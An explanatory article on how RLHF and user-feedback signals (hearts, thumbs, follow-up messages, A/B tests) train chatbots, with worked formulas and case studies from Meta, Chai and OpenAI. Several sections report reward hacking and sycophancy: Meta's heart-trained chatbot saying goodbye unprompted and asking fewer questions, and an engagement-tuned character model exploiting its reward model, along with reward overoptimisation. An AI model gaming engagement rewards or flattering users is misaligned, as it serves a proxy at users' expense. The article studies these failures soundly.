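# Training AI models on the preferences of large user populations: how the signals are aggregated and where they mislead

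## How does a human preference become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. People judge samples of the model's output, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

In early systems, the judges were raters, people whom a company pays to compare responses, usually under written guidelines. A company with a large chat product can also collect signals from its users, who leave a thumbs-up, choose between two answers or come back the next day. Users produce far more signals than a company could buy, and they are the people the product is for. But they disagree with one another, and they sometimes reward sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy. Training combines their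 judgments into one or a few scores. How well the resulting model serves its users depends partly on who did the judging and partly on the training process, which is much the same for every kind of judge.

### Origins

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number for how well the system has done. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for that number, and a person cannot score thousands of hours of practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that avoids both problems. It learns the reward from a small number of human judgments, and the program then practises against the learned reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The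 researchers asked for comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than absolute scores.

Other researchers applied the method to summarising text, and then *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to instructions of every kind. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and this was evidence that the method worked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the InstructGPT steps as the standard pipeline.

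### From judgments to a score

The process begins with a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. It can continue a document but often does not follow instructions. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, trains it to imitate good answers. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote many of these answers, and the training set contained about 13,000 prompts.

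Next, raters ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for this step, many of them from OpenAI's customers. They then built a reward model by taking a fine-tuned language model, removing its final layer and training it to read a prompt with a response and output a single number.

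Raters supply choices and the reward model has to supply numbers, so something must connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats the chance of preferring response A to response B as the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 70% of judgments favour A, the score gap that reproduces this figure is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives about 2.2. Training adjusts the reward model so that its score gaps make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

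The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the raters' own written answers scored zero on average. The formula also gives predictions for pairs that nobody compared. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 1.69, and A should beat C about 84% of the time.

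A 70% preference for A can arise in two ways. Every judge may find the choice close and pick A seven times in ten, or seven judges in ten may firmly prefer A while three firmly prefer B. The gap in scores is 0.85 in both cases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), notes that the method assumes annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a shared truth. Where the conflicts are real, fitting the scores amounts to holding a vote under a rule close to the Borda count. The two cases can seldom be distinguished in the InstructGPT data, because most comparisons went to only one contractor each to save money.

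Raters still often disagreed, and any two InstructGPT raters made the same choice about 73% of the time on average. In a separate test, reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of raters who had supplied their training data, and 70% accurate for raters whose data had not been used in training. A reward model of that period therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did, at least within a small group that OpenAI had screened and instructed.

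### From a score to a changed model

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In InstructGPT, each episode consisted of one prompt and one response, and the score covered only that response, not anything the customer did afterwards.

Left to run freely, this process would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore has a second term:

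expected reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, the calculation divides each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, takes the logarithm, and averages the results, weighted by how often the trained model gives each response. If training changed nothing, the KL divergence is zero. If the starting model gave answer A half the time and the trained model always gives A, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the starting model gave A only one time in ten, it would be ln 10, or about 2.3.

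Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The parameter β sets the optimisation pressure: a large β makes the penalty cheap and lets training push hard towards reward. (Rafailov and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues use the letter the other way round, so that a large β in their formulas means a strong penalty.)

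This objective has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as their starting point. Take the probability of each response under the starting model, multiply it by e^(β × reward), and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

π(y) = π_start(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

Z is the sum used for rescaling. The running example shows how much β matters. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, and A scores 0.85 higher because 70% of judgments favoured it.

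| Optimisation pressure β | Share of A after training, if it began at 50% | Share of A after training, if it began at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 2 | 84% | 38% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

At β = 1, if the model starts out equally likely to produce A or B, training happens to match the judges' split of 70% A and 30% B. At β = 5, the same judgments lead the model to produce B in only about one response in seventy. Halpern and colleagues conclude that an error that looks minor in the reward model can become large in the policy, because strong optimisation turns a small gap between scores into a large shift in behaviour.

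The right-hand column shows the influence of the starting model, which still keeps A to a minority of responses at β = 2. A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero under any reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on post-training, says that in practice reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot strengthen one that it never makes. The formula is also an idealisation. According to Shapira and colleagues, working algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, approximate it when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

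### Two other routes to the same end

Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N responses from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. N replaces β in controlling how strongly the scores affect the output. With N = 4, the chance that the chosen response comes from the top half of the starting model's output, as ranked by the reward model, is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94%. Shapira and colleagues show that, when there are no ties, best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by exactly N × u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of alternatives that the response scores at least as well as. For N = 4, the very best responses become four times as likely and a median response half as likely. This formula depends only on rank, whereas the β formula depends on the size of the gap between scores. Developers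 can apply best-of-N when the user asks a question, which requires generating N answers, or they can train the model on the selected responses.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. The exact solution gives the trained model's probabilities in terms of the rewards, and DPO inverts it to give the rewards in terms of the probabilities: r(y) equals (1/β) × ln(π(y)/π_start(y)), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The shared term would take a great deal of computation, but it cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. The result is a formula for the chance that a judge prefers A to B, written entirely in terms of the language model's own probabilities, which developers can fit to the comparison data as an ordinary classification problem. DPO makes the same assumptions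 about judges as Bradley-Terry. However, it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while reinforcement learning scores fresh output as the model changes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses reinforcement learning rather than DPO for this reason.

### What production systems add

Developers have since rearranged the pipeline and added other stages. Much of the reinforcement learning in current models uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference tuning altogether. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model trained with both kinds of reward. Its developers trained it first across 21 environments, including mathematics, code, safety and chat, then on software engineering, and finally in a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction-following and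 the quality of interaction. They used a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its assessment, and trained it partly on votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a smaller model in the same family, cites several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry ones. Both types of reward model supply scores, and training shifts the model towards high-scoring answers in the same way with either.

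Some "preference" data now contains no human preference. The open model family OLMo 3 is trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of the pairs in the DPO stage, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. The *Rufus-Air* team also collected no new labels and took every score in its RLHF stage from an existing open reward model.

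Companies that train on human feedback rarely rely on one reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written specification and liked by users. It states that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. OpenAI did not publish the weights, but Meta's researchers published theirs for one series of experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and set the weight on a model of users' heart reactions at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, and the team combined best-of-N (N = 4) with a KL penalty.

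The effect of a weight depends on the spread of the scores it multiplies. Suppose a system adds an accuracy score to w times an approval score. If one answer is a point better on accuracy and another is three points better on approval, the second wins once w exceeds one third, even though accuracy still has about three times the nominal weight of approval at that point.

### Raters and users

OpenAI closely directed the InstructGPT raters. It selected them with a screening test that included how often they agreed with its researchers, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model was partly learning the researchers' own preferences. The trained model hedged on simple questions with clear answers, and the researchers suspect this came directly from their instructions to reward humility about what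 is known.

Users give feedback without guidelines or pay. Han and colleagues describe this feedback as sparse, binary and occasionally adversarial. They still favor using it, arguing that paid experts represent users poorly once a product reaches a very large public, whose goals and values often differ from the experts'. They claim only that a heart reaction is a practical proxy for satisfaction.

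Replacing raters with users also removes one source of error but introduces another, because the two groups know different things. A rater judges an answer to someone else's question. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to infer what the customer had wanted and to skip a prompt if its purpose was very unclear, and the raters could not see where the answer would be used. A user knows what she meant and what she needs the answer for, but she has often asked because she does not know the answer, so she is less likely to notice a mistake that is stated confidently. A rater can at least be told to look for such mistakes.

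User feedback also differs in form. A thumbs-up or a heart usually applies to a single response, whereas a rater compares several responses to the same prompt, which cancels out the effects of the prompt itself. Han and colleagues therefore used a plain classifier instead of a Bradley-Terry model for the hearts, and trained it to estimate the probability that a given response in a given conversation would receive one. Its training data mixes the quality of the response with everything else that leads a person to react, including the subject of the conversation and the mood in which it ends.

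## What feedback do platforms collect from their users, and what does it leave out?

Users give some feedback deliberately, by clicking a heart or a thumbs-down or by choosing between two answers. Most signals, though, come from ordinary behaviour that a company interprets afterwards, such as when a user rephrases a question, points out a mistake, stops typing or comes back the next day. A company can train a model on these signals, or use them only to decide which of several finished models to release.

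### Clicks, choices and edits

Users rarely leave thumbs or emoji reactions. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a heart. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google and found thumbs on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which they attribute to users having little reason to interrupt their work. Meta's hearts are also concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one to end a conversation warmly, so hearts offer little guidance on how to answer a tax question.

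Companies use these clicks both to train models and to evaluate them. Meta trained on hearts, and OpenAI added thumbs data as a training reward in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. When OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users, it also counts their thumbs and their choices in side-by-side comparisons, where the product shows two answers and the user picks one. The company decides how often to ask for these choices, so it can collect more of them than spontaneous clicks. The choices have the same form as a rater's comparison, so they can be used directly to train a Bradley-Terry reward model.

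An edit may be even more informative, because the user supplies a better version of the model's draft. A request to regenerate an answer is harder to interpret, because the user may have disliked the first attempt or just wanted to see another, and the request doesn't show whether the second was better. There is little research on either signal. Nam and colleagues suggest that high regeneration rates are a possible sign of struggle, but they did not test this. Companies have long counted how many autocomplete suggestions programmers accept, but in a chat there is often nothing to accept.

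### The next message

Users who never click thumbs up or thumbs down may still type "that didn't work". Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the sentiment of every message after the first in a conversation. About 8% of turns showed positive or negative sentiment, 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating, and negative messages outnumbered positive ones by seven to one. The model's ratings matched human labels in 75% of a hand-checked sample. The researchers used the ratings to find conversations worth studying and did not train on them.

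Much of the public research draws on WildChat, a collection of conversations between GPT models and people who received free access in return for sharing their logs. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to check 148,715 multi-turn conversations against 18 criteria, such as gratitude or a request for revision, and found feedback in 12.8% of them. Dissatisfaction appeared in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. They counted any rephrasing of the request as negative feedback, which explains some of the gap. Automatic detection probably explains more of it, since GPT-4o-mini, the model they tested, caught only 36% of the feedback they had marked by hand.

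Users also don't always complain about things that other users would want changed. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. In that study, a model judged whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone asking the same question, and found that only 47.9% should. Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users were praising the model for not refusing an inappropriate request.

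Feedback that is useless for a shared model may still help one person's assistant. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) score the user's next message by keywords, with "redo" counting against the assistant and "thanks" in its favour, and give the score less weight if the topic has changed. The score affects which of that user's stored preferences the system retrieves, but doesn't change the language model. So far they have tested the method only on simulated users.

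### Continuing, returning and A/B tests

Every product logs whether a user sends another message, but someone who keeps typing may be enjoying the exchange or repeatedly trying to fix the same bug. In the Google data, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones.

Return visits come closer to what a company wants to know, but they provide little information about any particular answer. The average developer in the Google study had 97 turns across 17 conversations, and a return a month later does not show which of them helped. Users' average sentiment in one four-week period had a correlation of only 0.15 with whether they came back in the next.

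Han and colleagues looked for a quicker signal that could stand in for return visits. They compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for initial usage. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of messages given a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The link is weak, because if half of comparable users stay, 8% higher odds means about 52% stay, and ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts. Enthusiasts may also be more likely both to react and to return, regardless of the answers' quality. Han and colleagues caution that retention can be much harder to model than a reaction.

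Companies therefore tend to measure usage in aggregate with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare their behaviour. OpenAI's tests before a release cover usage patterns as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices. Companies use the results to choose between models, not to train them directly. Repeated selection still pushes the product towards whatever scores well on the metric, much as best-of-N sampling does for single answers.

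### Training without pairs

Meta's heart classifier can learn from a reaction to a single response, without a rejected alternative to compare it with. Han and colleagues built its dataset from a million responses, each with up to ten earlier turns of conversation, and labelled a response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Because hearts are rare, they over-sampled responses with hearts to make up 10% of the examples. This inflates the predicted probabilities but should largely preserve their order, which is what matters when choosing between answers.

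Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) dispenses with the reward model as well. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Like DPO, the method treats the change in a response's log-probability, r = ln(π(y)/π_start(y)), as an implied reward. DPO compares this with the reward of the rejected response. KTO compares it with a reference point z, the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, which is the average of r over the model's own outputs. Training maximises a value for each labelled response:

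good response: λ_good × σ((r − z)/β)

bad response: λ_bad × σ((z − r)/β)

Here σ is the logistic function, the λs are weights, and β is the optimisation pressure (Ethayarajh and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here). Before training, r and z are both zero, so with β and the weights set to 1, a good response has a value of 0.5. If training doubles the response's probability, r becomes 0.69 and the value rises to 0.67. But if the model has also drifted so far that z is 0.69, the value is still 0.5, so the model gains only by learning what is distinctive about good responses.

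The weights compensate for an imbalance between good and bad examples. When there is one good example for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good ones 10 to 15 times the weight. In one experiment, they discarded 90% of the good examples and KTO still outperformed DPO. Another model scored 53.5 on a set of school mathematics problems after KTO and 40.0 after DPO. The curve also flattens at its extremes, so KTO largely ignores responses that are very hard for the model to fit. This protects it from stray clicks, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also discard information the model needs. When judges contradict one another, equal weights push the model towards the majority's choice, which the researchers consider an advantage over DPO.

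However, their labels came mostly from comparison datasets that they had split into good and bad halves. Liu and colleagues tried KTO on feedback mined from real conversations, with mixed results. After training on WildChat data, Mistral-7B's score on WildBench, a test built from difficult user requests, rose from −19.0 to 11.7, while Vicuna-7B's fell from 26.0 to 24.3.

### Does the content of a complaint help?

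A complaint often explains what was wrong with an answer, which a bare label omits. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what each user wanted and write a new answer based on that summary, then paired it with the answer that had drawn the complaint. Training on the resulting 20,281 pairs raised the model Phi 3 from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers. But training on GPT-4's answers to ordinary prompts, without user feedback, raised it to 32.5%. For another model, Qwen 2, the version without user feedback did slightly better. Most of the improvement in these runs therefore seems to come from GPT-4. The benefit of user feedback looks clearer when each model wrote its own training answers, since all three models then scored between 1 and 4 points higher than their equivalents trained without it.

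Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that the complaints helped on short, simple questions and hurt on long ones. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on the simpler benchmark after training on answers that took the complaint into account, and 6.38 after training on fresh answers to the same prompts. On WildBench, it scored lower after training on the answers that took the complaint into account, with 23.4 compared to 28.0 for the fresh answers.

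Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such tests underrate feedback because the judge model cannot recognise the improvement. They asked models to revise answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, a large model resolved the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model did so 53% and 26% of the time. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint succeeded, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

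This is a serious objection to benchmarks that rely on model judges, but the evidence from real conversations is less reliable than the percentages make it seem. Another model decided whether each problem had been resolved, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81 for errors that the researchers had planted, and feedback still helped with these. The small model fixed 78% of them with feedback and 43% without.

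*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from users' follow-up messages, without labels or rewritten answers. It shows the model the user's next message, recalculates how likely each word of the model's earlier answer would have been, and penalizes the words that become less likely. If a user asks for only YES or NO and then complains about a full sentence, the method penalizes the surplus words. Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations raised Qwen3-8B from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on the same benchmark but lost about one point on hard mathematics and coding. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for deployed models that learn continuously from user interactions, although its own experiments used a fixed set of conversations.

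A method that learns from the user's next message can't use conversations that end after a single answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave out about 6,000 of their 20,000 available conversations for this reason. Some of those users presumably left because the answer gave them what they needed.

### Silence and self-selection

Meta's classifier, by contrast, counts silence as a negative. Those negatives include users who disliked the answer, users who were satisfied and moved on, and users who never discovered that holding a finger on a message brings up the heart. How often users react also depends on the type of answer. Han and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the effect.

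People also differ in how readily they click. Suppose that 20% of users like warm, chatty answers and leave a heart on 1% of the answers they like. The other 80% like brief answers but leave a heart on only 0.2% of them. Nobody leaves a heart on an answer they dislike. The company shows 100,000 answers of each style to a random mix of users.

| Group | Share of users | Style they like | Hearts per liked answer | Hearts collected |
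|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent reactors | 20% | Warm | 1% | 200 |
| Infrequent reactors | 80% | Brief | 0.2% | 160 |

The classifier learns that warm answers are more likely to earn a heart, so training moves the model towards a style that four in five users do not want. Each frequent reactor counts five times as much as any other user, so training favours the brief style only if its supporters outnumber the others by more than five to one. Of the brief answers, 79,840 went to people who liked them but did not react, and each of these counts as a failure.

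Counting only the answers that users rate does not solve this problem. If both groups give a thumbs-down to the style they dislike at the same rates as before, warm answers receive 200 thumbs up and 160 down, while brief answers receive 160 up and 200 down. An A/B test does not solve it either. Random assignment gives the two versions similar users, but the frequent reactors still supply most of the clicks in both.

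A company that knew how often each group reacts could weight each heart by the inverse of that rate. Hearts from the first group would count 100 times and those from the second 500 times, which recovers the true totals of 20,000 and 80,000. But the company has to identify the groups first, and it cannot reweight people who never react. The mix of people who click may also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. The share of such conversations in user-submitted feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say whether the change was in the chatbot, its users, or only the kind of user who gives feedback.

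Mined feedback also has a selection problem. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that dissatisfied users are more likely to speak up, so their dataset over-represents complaints. Their aim was to learn what most users want, so they built their test set from the most typical preferences in each cluster of similar requests. A model could therefore do well on the test set while failing everyone with unusual preferences.

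Requiring permission to use the data narrows the sample further. WildChat includes only users who agreed to share their conversations. Companies that let customers keep their chats out of training also lose part of the sample. If the customers who opt out want something different from an assistant, the model will not learn it from those who remain.

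## What happened when companies trained chatbots on user reactions?

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In early experiments, described in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled a chatbot's message a success if the user replied and a failure if the conversation stopped there. They trained a small reward model on these labels and used it for best-of-N sampling, typically with N = 4, without changing the chatbot's weights. Conversations grew longer as they trained the reward model on more data, with a gain of about 50% at 24 million messages. Across their A/B tests, the approach lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

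Chai wanted its chatbots to entertain, and its researchers assumed that people talk longer with a chatbot they enjoy. Meta has since published two more detailed accounts, one about its general assistant and one about a product closer to Chai's.

### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's general assistant leave a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages. Han and colleagues still chose hearts as their signal, partly because hearts are only weakly linked with retention, and tested how well their classifier predicted users' behaviour. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The two responses usually came from different conversations, though, so the classifier may partly have been recognising friendly chats. The team also scored ten earlier models on the same 10,000 prompts, and each model's average score had a correlation of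 0.95 with the change in hearts it had produced in a live test. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta could use the score, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to block releases that users would like less. But none of the ten models had been trained to get more hearts, and the score may be less reliable for models trained to raise it.

The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted heart reactions. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

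| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals run from 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and from 1% to 19% for the moderate one. These intervals treat every prompt as an independent trial, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The moderate version's gain could be close to zero.

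Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, but the gaps between scores are easier to interpret. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies that a judge would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, and the moderate version's gap of 0.07 implies about 52%. So the aggressive version was noticeably less helpful than the baseline, as Meta's paid annotators understood helpfulness, and the moderate version was only slightly less helpful.

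Training mostly changed the tone of responses, which became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their length stayed within about 2% of the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and the team decided it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

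### Why the model learned to say goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The farewell itself probably had little to do with this. A user who got what she came for says thank you, the chatbot wishes her a good day, and she leaves a heart on that last message before closing the app. The classifier has no record of why she was pleased, so it learns to associate the heart with the words of the farewell.

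After this training, the chatbots used those words even when nobody was ending the conversation. One user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Another typed gibberish, and the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, probably because questions keep a conversation going and people tend to leave hearts when it ends. When one user said their day was going badly, the baseline ended its reply by asking what was on their mind. The response with the higher heart score offered a list of resources instead.

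Side-by-side choices would have made this mistake less likely, because the same user, in the same mood, would have compared an answer that had a farewell with one that didn't. Han and colleagues instead suggest optimising for hearts only among answers that already score highly on helpfulness, but they have not tested this. In practice, they tried several weights and avoided the highest, and they say that such "friendliness hacks" limit how far they can optimise for hearts.

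### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta product that lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to increase engagement. They trained fifteen versions of the model between early 2024 and spring 2025, seven of them before the public launch. The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Each version after the launch went through a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

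The tests measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the share of days a user engaged with the product, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is total activity, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users who engaged at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose 50 of 100 users send 20 messages each in a week. If a new version keeps all of them and attracts ten more who send five each, breadth rises and total messages increase from 1,000 to 1,050, but depth falls from 20 to 17.5.

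The table below gives results for the eight versions released after launch. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval includes zero. The win rates show how often a reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's, on conversations with users and on conversations with Meta's testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
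|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved on both measures. In their detailed results, seven versions improved on each measure separately, but only six improved on both, and four of those six had statistically clear gains on both. Some of the improvement came from new features. The researchers attribute all of version 9's 1.7% gain in breadth to the introduction of image generation. In version 10, the model began adding pictures without being asked, which they call the main driver of engagement in that release.

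Optimising for engagement made the model worse at some things but not others. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, partly because annotators flagged and rewrote such replies. But version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of difficult mathematics problems and 66.6% on a programming test, while the Llama model that Meta used as its baseline scored 68.0% and 86.0%.

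Version 12 was the clearest failure. The reward model preferred its replies on 70.7% of user traffic, the highest rate of any version, but on only 43.7% of internal traffic, down from the previous version. Among users who engaged with it, engagement was about 2.9% lower than with the previous version. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably. They also mention a surge in emoji, but their detailed results show emoji in 16.7% of version 12's replies, barely more than in version 11 and fewer than in version 10.

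They responded by setting a ceiling of 65% on reward-model win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and treating a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. They say versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 also did well at 66.5%. The gap between the two rates distinguishes version 12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with 11 or less for every other version. Still, there was only one failure, and it was fairly small, so there is little evidence for either limit.

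### Why Meta kept user reactions out of reinforcement learning

The team also trained classifiers to predict whether users would continue within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write a comment. It decided against using these classifiers as rewards in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the classifier favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT, and it also matches what happened with hearts in Meta's assistant.

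The other two biases come from the conversation around the reply. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict reactions by identifying the activity. It could also rely too heavily on how satisfied the user had sounded in earlier turns. When training compares several replies to the same prompt, these biases largely cancel out because they affect every reply's score similarly. But a classifier that relies on context to predict reactions may have learned little about which reply is better.

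The team kept using the predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up as an extra score when selecting replies for the fine-tuning data. This still favours whatever users react to, but less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

Some problems would have remained even with a corrected reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues stripped all emoji from replies before scoring them, so that the reward could not favour them. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute the increase to the conversation history, because language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns.

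### Reward overoptimisation

The failure of version 12 follows a pattern that OpenAI researchers had already measured in experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that as training pushes a reward model's score higher, the quality that the score is supposed to represent rises at first and then falls. They call the decline overoptimisation.

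Measuring this with people would have required a very large number of judgments, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used these to train other reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of these imitations and checked the results with the original judge. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the judge's score followed these curves:

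best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. In the best-of-N formula, a describes the initial gain and b describes how quickly errors in the reward model reduce that gain. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b.

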